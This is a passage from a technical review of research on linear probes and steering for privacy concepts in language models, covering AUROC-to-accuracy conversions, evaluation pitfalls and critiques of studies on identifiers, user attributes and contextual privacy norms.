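where the gap is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as one score. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived this relationship for medical prediction, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses it for linear probes. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.33. A threshold halfway between the means then classifies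 Φ(2.33 / 2), or about 88%, of the texts in each class correctly.

Unlike the AUROC, precision, the share of flagged texts that are sensitive, also depends on how common sensitive texts are. Suppose a developer runs this classifier on 10,000 texts, of which 100 are sensitive. It flags 88 of the 100, along with about 1,210 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 7%. The table gives the same conversion for other scores.

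| Pairwise accuracy | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy with a halfway threshold | Precision if 1 text in 10 is sensitive | Precision if 1 text in 100 is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 72% | 23% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 88% | 44% | 7% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 95% | 68% | 16% |

A developer can raise the threshold, but the probe will then miss more sensitive texts. With an AUROC of 0.95, a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts catches just half of the sensitive ones, and still only about a third of the flagged texts are sensitive.

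The conversion seems to work reasonably well for real probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on a synthetic benchmark had accuracies between 97.5% and 99.2%. The formula gives 97.9% for an AUROC of 0.998. However, in Austin and Steyerberg's simulations, the formula became less reliable somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9 and was less accurate for skewed distributions, so the figures for 95% are best treated as rough.

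Probes with the same AUROC can have very different error rates if their scores are distributed differently. For example, a direction might detect phone numbers and emails perfectly but give home addresses the same scores as harmless text. If addresses make up 10% of the sensitive texts, the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A suitable threshold would catch 90% of sensitive texts with no false alarms, but it would miss practically every address. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) works out a more general case, in which only some of the texts in each class carry the signal. Histograms of the projections, which Zhang and colleagues print for five layers, help show how the classes are separated.

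The score also depends on the test texts. Austin and Steyerberg point out that the same model can be expected to get a higher AUROC in a more varied population. The same direction in the same language model will score higher on a test set of blatant leaks and plainly innocent sentences than on one full of borderline cases.

### How new the held-out texts are

Zhang and colleagues computed their directions from 2,000 texts and tested them on 1,000 others, which they describe as "similar to but disjoint from" the first set. Disjoint means no text is in both sets, which rules out the memorisation that Cover's result describes, but a text in one set can still be a near-copy of a text in the other.

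Many privacy datasets are synthetic, and researchers often generate the texts by filling names and numbers into templates. A test set made this way provides less evidence than the same number of independent texts. Under the equal-normal assumption, the variance formula in *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for an AUROC of 0.95 on 500 sensitive and 500 harmless texts. That formula assumes the texts are independent. If they came from ten templates per class, and all texts from one template had nearly the same score, there would be only about 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be closer to 5 points.

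The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when computing error bars. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* resamples people, keeping each person's exercises together, and Bulut resamples problems in the same way. For privacy texts, each group would be the texts that share a template.

Even with accurate error bars, a held-out score can mislead if the same templates appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose "You can reach me on …" introduces a phone number in hundreds of sensitive texts and never appears in a harmless one. A direction that tracks this phrase will score well on held-out texts with new names and numbers. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all texts from the same template on one side of the split. They should keep matched pairs together too. If a pair is split, a probe that has memorised the story will tend to give the test text the label of the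 training text. This lowers the score, because the two texts have opposite labels.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* uses a stricter split, training the probe without one type of error and then testing it on that type. The equivalent for personal identifiers would be to compute a direction from addresses and emails and test it on phone numbers. A high score on phone numbers would be much stronger evidence of a general concept than the same score on new addresses and emails.

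### Linearly separable, one direction or several

A high held-out score shows that a linear readout, computed from one set of texts at a given layer and token position, also ranks similar texts correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer from their 95% score that the model has internal representations of personal identifiers and that their vectors represent these effectively. The first claim needs controls for surface cues, since a readout may generalise because the two sets share wording. The second is a claim about geometry, which the score alone doesn't settle.

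Two classes are linearly separable if one plane divides all the positives from all the negatives. This is a property of the particular texts, and Cover's result makes it nearly worthless as evidence when the set is small. Linear separability is also a stricter condition than a high score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* states that a linear probe succeeds only if the two classes are linearly separable, but the classes' scores still overlap at an AUROC of 0.95.

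A model represents a concept by one direction if the position of a hidden state along that direction tracks the concept across different kinds of text, whatever else they contain. This is a much stronger claim than that a direction separates held-out pairs. Suppose a toy model has three perpendicular axes, one each for phone numbers, emails and addresses, and each axis is 1 if the text has that identifier and 0 otherwise. If each positive text has one identifier and the three kinds are equally common, the difference of means points along (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Every text with one identifier scores 0.58 and every text without any scores 0, so the held-out score is perfect. But the model has three separate directions and no general one for identifiers, and the difference of means only averages the three. A direction computed from phone numbers alone would be (1, 0, 0), which gives emails and addresses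 a score of 0.

In this toy model, the concept occupies a subspace of three directions. If a straight line can divide the clusters in Zhang and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, the direction perpendicular to that line separates the texts just as well on its own, so the clusters aren't evidence for a subspace in real models.

Sometimes no single direction works at all. Suppose one axis is +1 for medical information and −1 for financial information, and another is +1 if the recipient is a doctor and −1 if it is an accountant. Sharing is appropriate when the two match:

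| Information | Recipient | Position | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Doctor | (+1, +1) | Yes |
| Financial | Accountant | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Medical | Accountant | (+1, −1) | No |
| Financial | Doctor | (−1, +1) | No |

These are again the corners of the square, and opposite corners share a label. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A non-linear probe that can multiply the two numbers makes no errors, because the product is +1 for appropriate sharing and −1 for inappropriate sharing. This arrangement is a realistic concern for privacy, since contextual integrity is largely about whether the information suits the recipient.

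Researchers can check for non-linear encoding by training a small neural network as a second probe on the same hidden states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* did this for truthfulness in three model families and found nearly identical curves across layers for both kinds of probe, which suggests that the truthfulness signal in those models is roughly linear. Where only the non-linear probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a concept vector can't capture. A linear probe can therefore score near 0.5 in an early layer where the model already encodes the type of information and the recipient, but not yet whether they match.

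## Experiments on personal identifiers and personal attributes

Personal identifiers are easier to probe for than appropriate sharing, because whether a text contains a phone number doesn't depend on who receives it. A single direction could plausibly track them, and Zhang and colleagues report finding one in several open language models. Other researchers have trained classifiers on hidden states to find email addresses, to tell a remembered home address from an invented one, and to guess a user's age. High scores are common, but only some of the experiments test whether a model distinguishes private from harmless text.

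### Projections by layer

Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from reading out the personal details in scanned documents and ID cards. A vision-language model turns the image into vectors and passes them, with the user's question, to an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues looked for the identifier direction in this language model using only text, because they assumed the concept would be the same whether the details arrived as text or as a picture. Their main models were Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B.

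The texts came from a Kaggle competition on detecting personal details in educational data. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 of them to compute the first principal component at each layer (uncentred, according to their formula) and another 1,000 for testing.

Vicuna-7B reached the pairwise accuracy of over 95% in its later layers. At layers 5 and 10, texts with identifiers scored about the same as texts without them, but at layers 20 and 30 the two groups' scores differed clearly. Vicuna-13B did better in the early layers, and its accuracy was over 80% in almost all layers.

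At least part of the failure in early layers seems to come from the estimator. The groups formed distinct clusters on two components, so the hidden states at those layers already contained information that distinguished them. The first component missed this information, as in the earlier example with two axes. The clusters therefore count against the conclusion that Vicuna-7B starts to represent identifiers only after layer 5 and does so by layer 20.

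It is hard to say how large that part is, because Zhang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and give no accuracy for two components. They suggest that one component represents the greatest variance in texts with identifiers and the other the greatest variance in texts without them. But both components come from the same set of differences between positives and negatives, so neither is specific to one group. Computing the difference of class means, or training a logistic probe, on the same hidden states at every layer would be more informative. If accuracy were already high at layer 5, the rise with depth would mostly be due to the choice of estimator. If accuracy still rose steeply, the cause would have to be in the hidden states themselves.

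### The words in front of the texts

Zhang and colleagues introduced their texts with wording that mentioned "sensitive" or "no private" information, so the model's input included the correct label. The direction may therefore track those words instead of the identifiers.

If an identifier adds a to a text's projection, and the word "sensitive" in the introduction adds b compared with "no private", then the gap between positives, which have both, and harmless texts, which have neither, is a + b. A large gap could therefore come from the identifiers, the introductions, or both. To separate the two effects, a researcher could swap the introductions, so that texts with identifiers follow "no private information" and harmless texts follow "sensitive information". The gap would then be a − b, which is negative if the introductions have the larger effect.

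The paper does not specify whether the test texts also had introductions, which affects how to interpret the 95% accuracy. If they had none, the direction must have responded to something in the texts themselves, and the result is fairly good evidence that it is sensitive to identifiers or to whatever else distinguishes those texts. If they did have introductions, a direction that responded only to the words "sensitive" and "no private" could have been just as accurate.

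In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues add that the hidden states came from "all token positions", but they don't explain how they combined these into one score per text. If they included the introduction's tokens, some of the differences come directly from the hidden states at "sensitive" and "no private". Using only the last token would not remove the problem, since attention can carry information from the introduction to any later position.

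### Steering models to refuse

Zhang and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the weights of several layers (15 to 25 in Vicuna-7B) to make the models protect personal details. They expected this to produce refusals because the direction is meant to represent both the presence of an identifier and the harm of leaking it, and chat models have usually had some training in refusing harmful requests. They say the method won't work on a model without such training. Their formula adds a vector to a weight matrix, but they don't explain how this addition works, so it is unclear whether every hidden state shifts by the same amount.

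They tested the steered models on 1,000 images of tables filled with synthetic personal details and 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces next to invented names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The questions asked for a detail, such as "Where does this person live?" For comparison, they used general questions about images and a set of real scanned documents. They also tried reminding the model in the prompt not to carry out such tasks. The table shows how often each model refused.

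| Task and defence | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of personal details, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tables of personal details, reminder | 65.2% | 81.3% | 91.9% |
| Tables of personal details, steering | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Faces with personal details, no defence | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Faces with personal details, reminder | 50.6% | 83.7% | 66.5% |
| Faces with personal details, steering | 95.4% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
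| General image questions, steering | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Scanned documents, personal details, steering | 96.5% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Scanned documents, other questions, steering | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The paper's headline refusal rate of 93.3% is the average of the six steering results for tables and faces. Steering outperformed the reminder in every case, although the difference for Vicuna-7B on faces was less than one percentage point. When Zhang and colleagues put the reminder in the system message, which sets a model's general instructions, both Vicuna models refused every request, including the harmless ones. Steering gave similar results on newer models. For example, Qwen2-72B refused 95.4% of questions about personal details in scanned documents and 0.1% of the others.

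Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase or was nonsensical, which can happen when the weights change too much. They don't report how many of the refusals were nonsense, so the share of proper refusals could be lower than 93.3%. The refusal rate on general image questions was at most 1.3%, which suggests that the model hadn't broken down altogether, since it would then have produced nonsense on harmless tasks too. But it could still have broken down mainly on requests for personal details.

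The steering also had to be at the right strength. In Mistral-7B, refusals of both requests for addresses and harmless questions rose sharply within a narrow range of coefficients. At around 0.4 to 0.6, the model refused the requests for addresses and still answered the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues kept the same settings across datasets, which makes it less likely that the results come from tuning for each dataset.

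On the images of faces, the steered models refused requests for addresses more often (at least 97.1%) than requests for emails (79.1% to 87.3%) or phone numbers (80.4% to 87.6%). (The text of Zhang and colleagues' preprint gives 35% for emails in Vicuna-7B, but its table and the published version give 79.1%.) Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models treat addresses as more sensitive, or that the texts used to compute the direction favoured addresses. The published version also reports that steering worked for social security and credit card numbers in the scanned documents, even though the texts used to compute the direction did not target these numbers. This is some evidence that the direction is fairly general.

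However, every request in the tables-and-faces test asked for a personal detail, and none of the harmless tasks did. The steered model could therefore have distinguished the two by the question alone, without recognising any identifier in the image. The scanned documents don't rule this out, because Zhang and colleagues sorted them by what the accompanying question asked. A further test could ask for the hair colour of a person whose address appears in the same image, or for a company's helpline number. A model that refuses both is reacting to more than private contact details.

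The introductions also allow another explanation for the steering results. If the direction partly encodes being told that a text is sensitive, adding it may work like a stronger version of the reminder. Steering would then be useful for preventing leaks, but it would be weaker evidence that the model had recognised the details as private by itself.

### Detecting email addresses

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried to stop two small open models, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b, from revealing email addresses. The models had memorised the addresses during further training on the Enron emails, a large collection of real company correspondence. The researchers used linear probes to choose a single layer to change, the one whose hidden states best distinguished texts with email addresses from texts without them.

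The researchers took texts of fewer than 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and searched them for email addresses with a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of a certain form. They found 20,976 texts with an address and added the same number without one. They averaged the hidden states over each text, trained a logistic probe at every layer on 80% of the texts, and tested the probes on the rest.

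Accuracy in Gemma2-2b was already 92.9% after the first layer. It peaked at 94.7% at block 9 (counting from 0) and fell to 91.5% at block 25, the last. The probes did slightly worse at the end of the network than at the beginning, quite unlike the curve for Vicuna-7B. Several differences could explain this. Frikha and colleagues trained on labels, used about twenty times as many texts, and looked only for emails. They also averaged over all tokens, so their probe could detect an "@" directly from the hidden state at its position, whereas a probe on the last token depends on attention to carry that information forward.

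The regular expression defines the correct answers, so a program searching for the same pattern would always be right without a language model. The probe's 94.7% shows that information about email addresses remains after averaging, which is much less than recognising personal information. An address for general enquiries counts as a positive just as a private address does, and the negatives may include names or phone numbers because the search excluded only email addresses. The probe could also use other differences between the texts, for example if more of those with email addresses are letters or contact pages.

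Block 9 is also not clearly the best choice. The test set has about 8,390 texts, so an accuracy of 94.7% has a standard error of roughly 0.24 percentage points, and six other blocks come within half a point of it. Frikha and colleagues also support the choice with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active features, in this case 512 out of 65,536. When they replaced the hidden states at block 9 with the rebuilt versions, the model leaked emails just as often as before, in 5.15% of attempts. The same replacement at block 20 lowered the rate to 3.27%. They take this to mean that features for personal details become less prominent or change form in deeper layers. But the autoencoder may simply rebuild the hidden states less accurately at block 20, which would also disrupt the model's memory of email addresses.

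Frikha and colleagues prompted the model with 3,300 names in four templates, such as "The email address of [NAME] is", and counted how often it produced the right address. Setting 2,000 of the autoencoder's features to zero reduced leakage from 5.15% to 0.01% and lowered the average score on three question-answering benchmarks from 58.52% to 58.05%. Subtracting a large multiple of a probe's direction reduced leakage to 0%, with a benchmark score of 57.96%. Removing 2,000 coordinates of the hidden state without the autoencoder had the same effect on leakage but lowered the benchmark score to 55.4%.

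Frikha and colleagues reduced disclosure by subtracting their direction, and Zhang and colleagues did so by adding theirs. Subtracting the features of email addresses probably makes a model less able to produce one, while adding a "sensitive information" direction probably makes it more likely to refuse. The benchmarks in *PrivacyScalpel* test general knowledge, science and physical reasoning, so they would not show whether the model also lost the ability to write a harmless address. A direction for the format of email addresses would be enough to explain the results.

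### Labelling each token

To remove personal details from messages, a company needs to know which words are private, and a probe that scores a whole text doesn't identify them. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that the interpretability company Goodfire built for this purpose with Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm. It filters messages to Rakuten's AI agent. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the agent's main model, and a classifier reads the small model's hidden states after layer 12. The classifier labels each token as a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email or none of these.

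For privacy reasons, Goodfire and Rakuten trained the classifiers entirely on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. This is a stricter test than most of the experiments described so far, because the real messages differ from the synthetic ones in format, length and mix of identifiers. A classifier that read sparse autoencoder features lost considerably less performance on real messages than one that read the hidden states directly. The larger drop for raw hidden states illustrates the problem with synthetic test sets described earlier.

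The best classifier had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers prompted the same model to find the personal details. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the real identifiers and most of what it flags is real.) Goodfire interprets the gap as a sign that the hidden states contain information that is hard to elicit by prompting. This seems right but incomplete, because the classifier had also learned from labelled examples what counts as an identifier and where each one begins and ends. Training on text can give similar results. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the best classifier when the boundaries had to be exact and beat it when finding half an identifier counted as correct.

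Goodfire's best classifiers were also nonlinear. It tried logistic regression, but random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, worked better. A decision tree can apply one rule if a feature is high and another if it is low, which a linear probe can't do. The 96% result therefore shows that the hidden states contain usable information about identifiers, but it doesn't show whether a single direction captures that information.

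### Remembered and invented details

If a model answers "Where does Christopher Wheeler live?" with a street address, any detector of identifiers should flag the answer, but the harm depends partly on whether the address is real. In *PrivacyXray*, He, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to use a model's internal states to detect whether such an answer is real. They generated 5,000 fictional people with 16 kinds of personal detail each, fine-tuned five models on samples of this data, and asked the models about these people. Answers that matched the training data were the positive examples, and wrong answers to the same sorts of question were the negative ones.

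Their method tracks how the model arrives at the first token of its answer. At each layer, they multiply the hidden state by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer, which gives a provisional probability for every possible next token. They measure how confident these predictions are and how similar the most probable tokens are to each other, both within a layer and from one layer to the next. A neural network combines these measurements with the probabilities of the tokens in the finished answer. In one example with a correct answer, the same token was the most probable throughout the last five layers, while in one with an incorrect answer, the most probable token kept changing.

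He and colleagues report an average accuracy of 92.69% across the five models, on data where guessing would give 50%. An existing method that reads the hidden state at a single layer reached 87.79% after retraining on the same data, so most of the information was available without comparing layers.

The detector was less accurate on kinds of detail that were not in its training data. He and colleagues trained it on some kinds of numerical detail, and its accuracy fell from 88.34% on those kinds to 79.50% on phone numbers, bank accounts and appointment dates. For details expressed in words, accuracy fell from 93.75% on familiar kinds to 68.37% on jobs, diagnoses and prescriptions. They also tested the detector on two models that they had not fine-tuned, using 100 real questions and answers from public sources about details such as people's birthdays and universities. Its average accuracy was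 about 69%.

These results concern memory more than sensitivity. A correct home address and an invented one are both personal identifiers in form, so a direction for identifiers should give them similar scores. A model can also recall a country's capital as confidently as somebody's bank account number. He et al. fine-tuned and tested the same method on a mixture of private emails and general facts, and accuracy ranged from 77.43% to 91.13% across models. The method probably detects confident recall of any kind, which is useful for auditing leaks but doesn't show that the model treats the recalled fact as private.

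In Phi-3-medium, the measure of similarity between layers was most informative around the middle of the network, became less so in deeper layers, and improved sharply near the end. Accuracy was 84.71% using only the first half of the layers and 84.69% using only the second half.

### Reading a user's age, gender or status

A model can also infer personal facts that nobody has stated. For example, a user who mentions a pension and two grandchildren is probably an older adult, and a chatbot may adjust its answers to suit. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind the location study described earlier, investigated this in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older chat model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they trained linear probes to read four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

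Labelled conversations of this kind were not readily available, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users with assigned attributes, producing between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probes on the hidden state at the last token of that sentence. They trained a second set, called control probes, on the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, without the added sentence. The table gives the best accuracy across layers on held-out conversations.

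| Attribute | With the added sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% |

The added sentence helped by only two or three percentage points, so the model had mostly encoded these attributes without being asked about them. Zhang and colleagues could have tested the effect of their introductions in a similar way, by computing a second direction from texts without the introductions.

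With the added sentence, the probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes were not just picking up information from the raw text. That is plausible, but even a probe that relied on simple word clues could improve with depth, because attention needs some layers to bring clues from a long conversation to the last token.

The probes were less accurate on real people. Chen and colleagues asked 19 participants to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with the chatbot while a dashboard displayed its estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. These figures are rough because the participants were few and highly educated, but a drop is unsurprising, since a language model playing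 an older man may give more stereotypical clues than an actual older man would.

Chen and colleagues also added the probe directions to the hidden states at layers 20 to 29 and compared the answers to 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 judged which of two answers suited which kind of user, and was right for 93% to 100% of questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the probes that had read the attributes more accurately. In one troubling case, when they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. The directions evidently influence the model's answers, so the information is available to the model as well as to the probe.

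These experiments don't test whether the model represents age or income as private. An age probe learns to separate older users from younger ones, whether or not they want to disclose their age. If a newspaper gives a politician's age and a confidential medical note gives the same age for a patient, the probe should give the same reading for both. A privacy probe would have to separate these two cases and give similar scores to confidential notes about people of different ages. The two probes need unrelated labels, so a model could support either one perfectly without supporting the other at all.

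The 2026 location study comes closer to testing for privacy because its labels indicate how precisely a model should answer, not just the location. A comparable experiment on user attributes would keep the user's age fixed and vary whether revealing it was acceptable.

Decoding an attribute is still relevant to privacy because it shows that the hidden states hold sensitive facts the user never stated. Anyone with access to the hidden states and a suitable probe could recover those facts with roughly the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured. Seven of their 19 participants raised privacy concerns after seeing the dashboard, and some worried that companies would use the estimates for targeted advertising. One participant nevertheless preferred being able to see and adjust the estimates to having them remain invisible.

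## Experiments on appropriate and inappropriate sharing

Wang and colleagues looked for a signal that separates appropriate from inappropriate sharing in four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They conclude that the models encode privacy norms almost perfectly but still leak secrets, and that steering along three directions together can nearly stop the leaks. But they used very different prompts to measure the norms and the leaks, and the steering left the one model they checked unable to follow ordinary instructions.

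### Reading a judgement before the model gives it

For each text in their 500 matched pairs, Wang and colleagues used a template to ask the model to evaluate the described practice from a privacy perspective. The template ends with the unfinished sentence "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", and they recorded the hidden state at its last token. The next word would be the model's answer, so this hidden state can reflect preparation for that answer as well as an understanding of the text. They didn't have the model finish the sentence, so we don't know how often its answer would have been right.

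At each layer, Wang and colleagues computed the first principal component of the mean-centred pair differences and trained a logistic probe with five-fold cross-validation. On their own texts, the component's AUROC rose from 0.53 in early layers to above 0.90 in deeper ones. The probe did better, with a perfect AUROC at its best layer in all four models. But they generated the texts from templates, and although they describe balancing the two classes in each fold, they don't describe keeping each template on one side of the split. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the probe would work on texts written by somebody else.

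The better test is ConfAIde, a benchmark for contextual privacy by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2024). Wang and colleagues tested their readouts on its second tier, which consists of short descriptions of information flows. The first component had an AUROC of only 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Three components together reached 0.77, and using five or ten was no better. The logistic probe's AUROC rose smoothly across the layers from 0.56 to 0.84. This is the most impressive probing result in the paper, because the probe was trained only on the synthetic texts.

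### Does privacy need more than one direction?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the contrast between 0.43 and 0.77 that a single direction can't capture contextual privacy, but their logistic probe also uses just one. They write that the probe learns a "multi-dimensional decision boundary". The boundary is a plane with thousands of dimensions, but the probe scores every text with one list of weights. If they combined the three components linearly, that score also used a single direction, because any weighted sum of three vectors is itself a vector. The 0.84 therefore shows that one direction, which PCA didn't return, ranks the ConfAIde texts fairly well.

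Their explanation is that each pair changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, so the first component mixes two norms into one axis. Mixing alone shouldn't do this much harm. Suppose one axis tracks the recipient and another tracks the transmission principle, and the two texts in every pair differ by one unit on each. The average difference then points along (0.71, 0.71). In new pairs where only the recipient changes, the two texts' scores along that direction still differ by 0.71, in the right order. The logistic probe was trained on the same mixed pairs, and it transferred well.

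Mean-centring explains the contrast more directly, since it removes the shift that all the pairs share. However, the component scored above 0.90 on the synthetic texts in deeper layers, which centring should have prevented if the shift were about the same size in every pair. The shift may have been much larger for some types of information than for others, or the code may not centre the differences as the paper describes. The component also improved sharply on ConfAIde at around layer 15, so its low score there doesn't apply to every layer.

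Wang and colleagues say that their code and data are available, so computing the difference of class means from the same hidden states and scoring it on ConfAIde could settle much of this. If it does about as well as the probe, centring (or PCA more generally) obscured a usable direction. If it also scores around 0.43, the shift between appropriate and inappropriate texts in their synthetic data doesn't carry over to ConfAIde without the probe's reweighting.

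Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether one direction is enough. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained linear probes to detect requests for information that the requester shouldn't get, and they report that the relevant direction depends on the context. This supports Wang and colleagues' view better than the PCA result does. The location study by Chen and colleagues suggests that one direction may be enough, but only for the much narrower question of how precisely to name a place. The average hidden state moves in similar directions from the vague level to the country-or-city level and from there to the exact level. Each model's highest cosine similarity between the two shifts at any layer was between 0.55 and 0.93 across the four models. A single axis may work well for such a graded scale even if it can't represent every norm about who may tell what to whom.

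### Testing for separate subspaces

Wang and colleagues then tested whether information type, recipient and transmission principle each have their own directions. They used the 1,500 texts that vary one parameter at a time, 500 per parameter. For each parameter, they applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA) at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. LDA finds directions along which labelled groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group, and a parameter's five values give at most four such directions. They reduced each text to its coordinates along these four directions, then trained a classifier on the coordinates to identify the text's value, such as "employer" or "journalist".

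Wang and colleagues got perfect accuracy using each parameter's own subspace. When they projected the texts for one parameter into another parameter's subspace, accuracy fell to between 19% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that the model represents the three parameters independently.

The perfect accuracy may be an artefact. The researchers fitted the LDA on all 500 texts and their labels and cross-validated only the later classifier, so the texts held out from the classifier had already helped to choose the coordinates. The hidden states of these models have more than 3,500 dimensions, so by the result from Cover described earlier, a linear readout can fit any labelling of 500 texts. Even with random labels, there are four directions that send all the texts with the same label to exactly the same point. A classifier using those coordinates would make no errors, and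 cross-validating only the classifier wouldn't reveal the problem.

Whether LDA finds such directions depends on how the software handles having more dimensions than texts, so the result could still be genuine. Shuffling the five labels at random and repeating the whole procedure would test this. If accuracy stays near 100%, the original score is not evidence about the model, but if it drops to around 20%, the original score is valid. An even better test would fit the LDA without the held-out texts and keep all five versions of each situation in the same split.

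I expect accuracy would stay high in a proper test, because the task is easy. The texts state who the recipient is, so a probe can tell "a journalist" from "an employer" if the hidden state retains some trace of those words, whether or not it represents the appropriateness of the flow. Texts that varied the day of the week, the city and the colour of somebody's shirt would probably produce the same pattern, with perfect accuracy for each attribute in its own subspace and chance accuracy in the others.

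Wang and colleagues also compared the first principal components of the three sets of texts. As a baseline, they randomly split the 1,500 texts into three equal groups 1,000 times and computed each group's first component. The real components were less similar than those of the random groups, by 2.1 standard deviations in Mistral (p = 0.05), 3.7 in Llama-2 and 6.1 in Llama-3.1 and Qwen. But three random samples of the same mixture should have nearly identical first components, so almost any three datasets with different content would look dissimilar by comparison. The test shows that the three sets of texts differ, but it falls far short of showing that a model represents three separate privacy norms.

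### The "privacy awareness gap"

To test how the models behave, Wang and colleagues wrote 200 role-plays like the earlier one in which Cameron knows about Alex's eating disorder. Sharing is appropriate in half of them and inappropriate in the rest. The prompt doesn't ask about privacy. The model answers in character, and GPT-4o-mini labels the answer. Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of the role-plays.

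Wang and colleagues also used ConfAIde's third tier, which has 270 scenarios in which several people share confidences. The leakage rates were 23.7% for Llama-2, 24.1% for Llama-3.1, 25.9% for Mistral and 38.5% for Qwen. They call the contrast between these rates and the perfect probe scores a "privacy awareness gap". On their reading, the models encode the right norm but fail to act on it.

The 42.5% figure is harder to interpret than the ConfAIde rates. If only answers in the inappropriate half can count as leaks, the model gave away 85 of 100 secrets. If GPT-4o-mini also labelled proper disclosures as leaks, the model gave away fewer than that. The published instructions for GPT-4o-mini state that the assistant should not reveal the information, which is correct for only half of the role-plays.

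The larger problem is that the probe and the role-plays used different prompts. The probe read hidden states from a prompt that asked for a privacy judgement, which encourages the model to compute one. A model playing Cameron has to write a natural reply to a worried colleague, and may never compute whether that reply breaks a confidence. Wang and colleagues report no probe scores for the role-play hidden states, so their results are equally consistent with a model that can judge privacy but does so only when asked.

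Applying the same probe to the hidden state just before Cameron's reply could tell these possibilities apart. If the probe still separates secrets from shareable information there, and the model leaks the secrets anyway, then the model represents the norm but fails to act on it. If the probe fails, the norm is missing when the model needs it. A developer can amplify a signal that exists, but must otherwise get the model to consider whether the information should be shared.

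A similar gap appears in behavioural tests, which don't use hidden states. *PrivacyLens*, a benchmark of 493 scenarios, tests models both with direct questions and as agents carrying out tasks. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), which summarises its results, models often behave differently in the two settings, and leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. Again, a model might represent the norm but fail to use it during a task, or it might apply the norm only when a question brings it up.

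Das and Fioretto come closer to the missing measurement. They read the hidden state at the end of an ordinary request to an agent, such as an insurance assistant that holds a customer's records and has instructions on what each kind of person may learn. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the best probe for single requests detected every improper request with no false alarms. However, the dataset pairs 80 prompts with 200 customer profiles, and the split only prevented the same prompt-profile pair from appearing in both training and test data. A prompt could appear in both with different customers, so the probe could do very well by recognising prompts. It also detects what the requester wants, which is only part of what a model must determine before it answers.

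The location study has a cleaner design. Chen and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and compared a linear probe of that state with the model's reply on 243 held-out images. The probe identified the appropriate level of detail for 54% to 59% of the images, depending on the model, while the replies matched it for only 28% to 47%. Always choosing the most common level would have been right for 40%. So the hidden states contain some information about the appropriate level that the replies don't reflect, although the probe is wrong for more than two in five images.

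The probe's advantage doesn't establish that the models represented the appropriate level of location detail but failed to act on it. The probe had learned from 717 labelled images what annotators consider appropriate, while the models had not been told to protect locations. When Chen and colleagues asked the models directly which level was appropriate, the answers were right 44.9% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% for a readout based on a single direction and two thresholds. If a model can't give the right level when asked, the probe's advantage may come largely from the labels. The image features the probe uses, such as a private house or a famous tower, would be present in the hidden states of any competent vision model.

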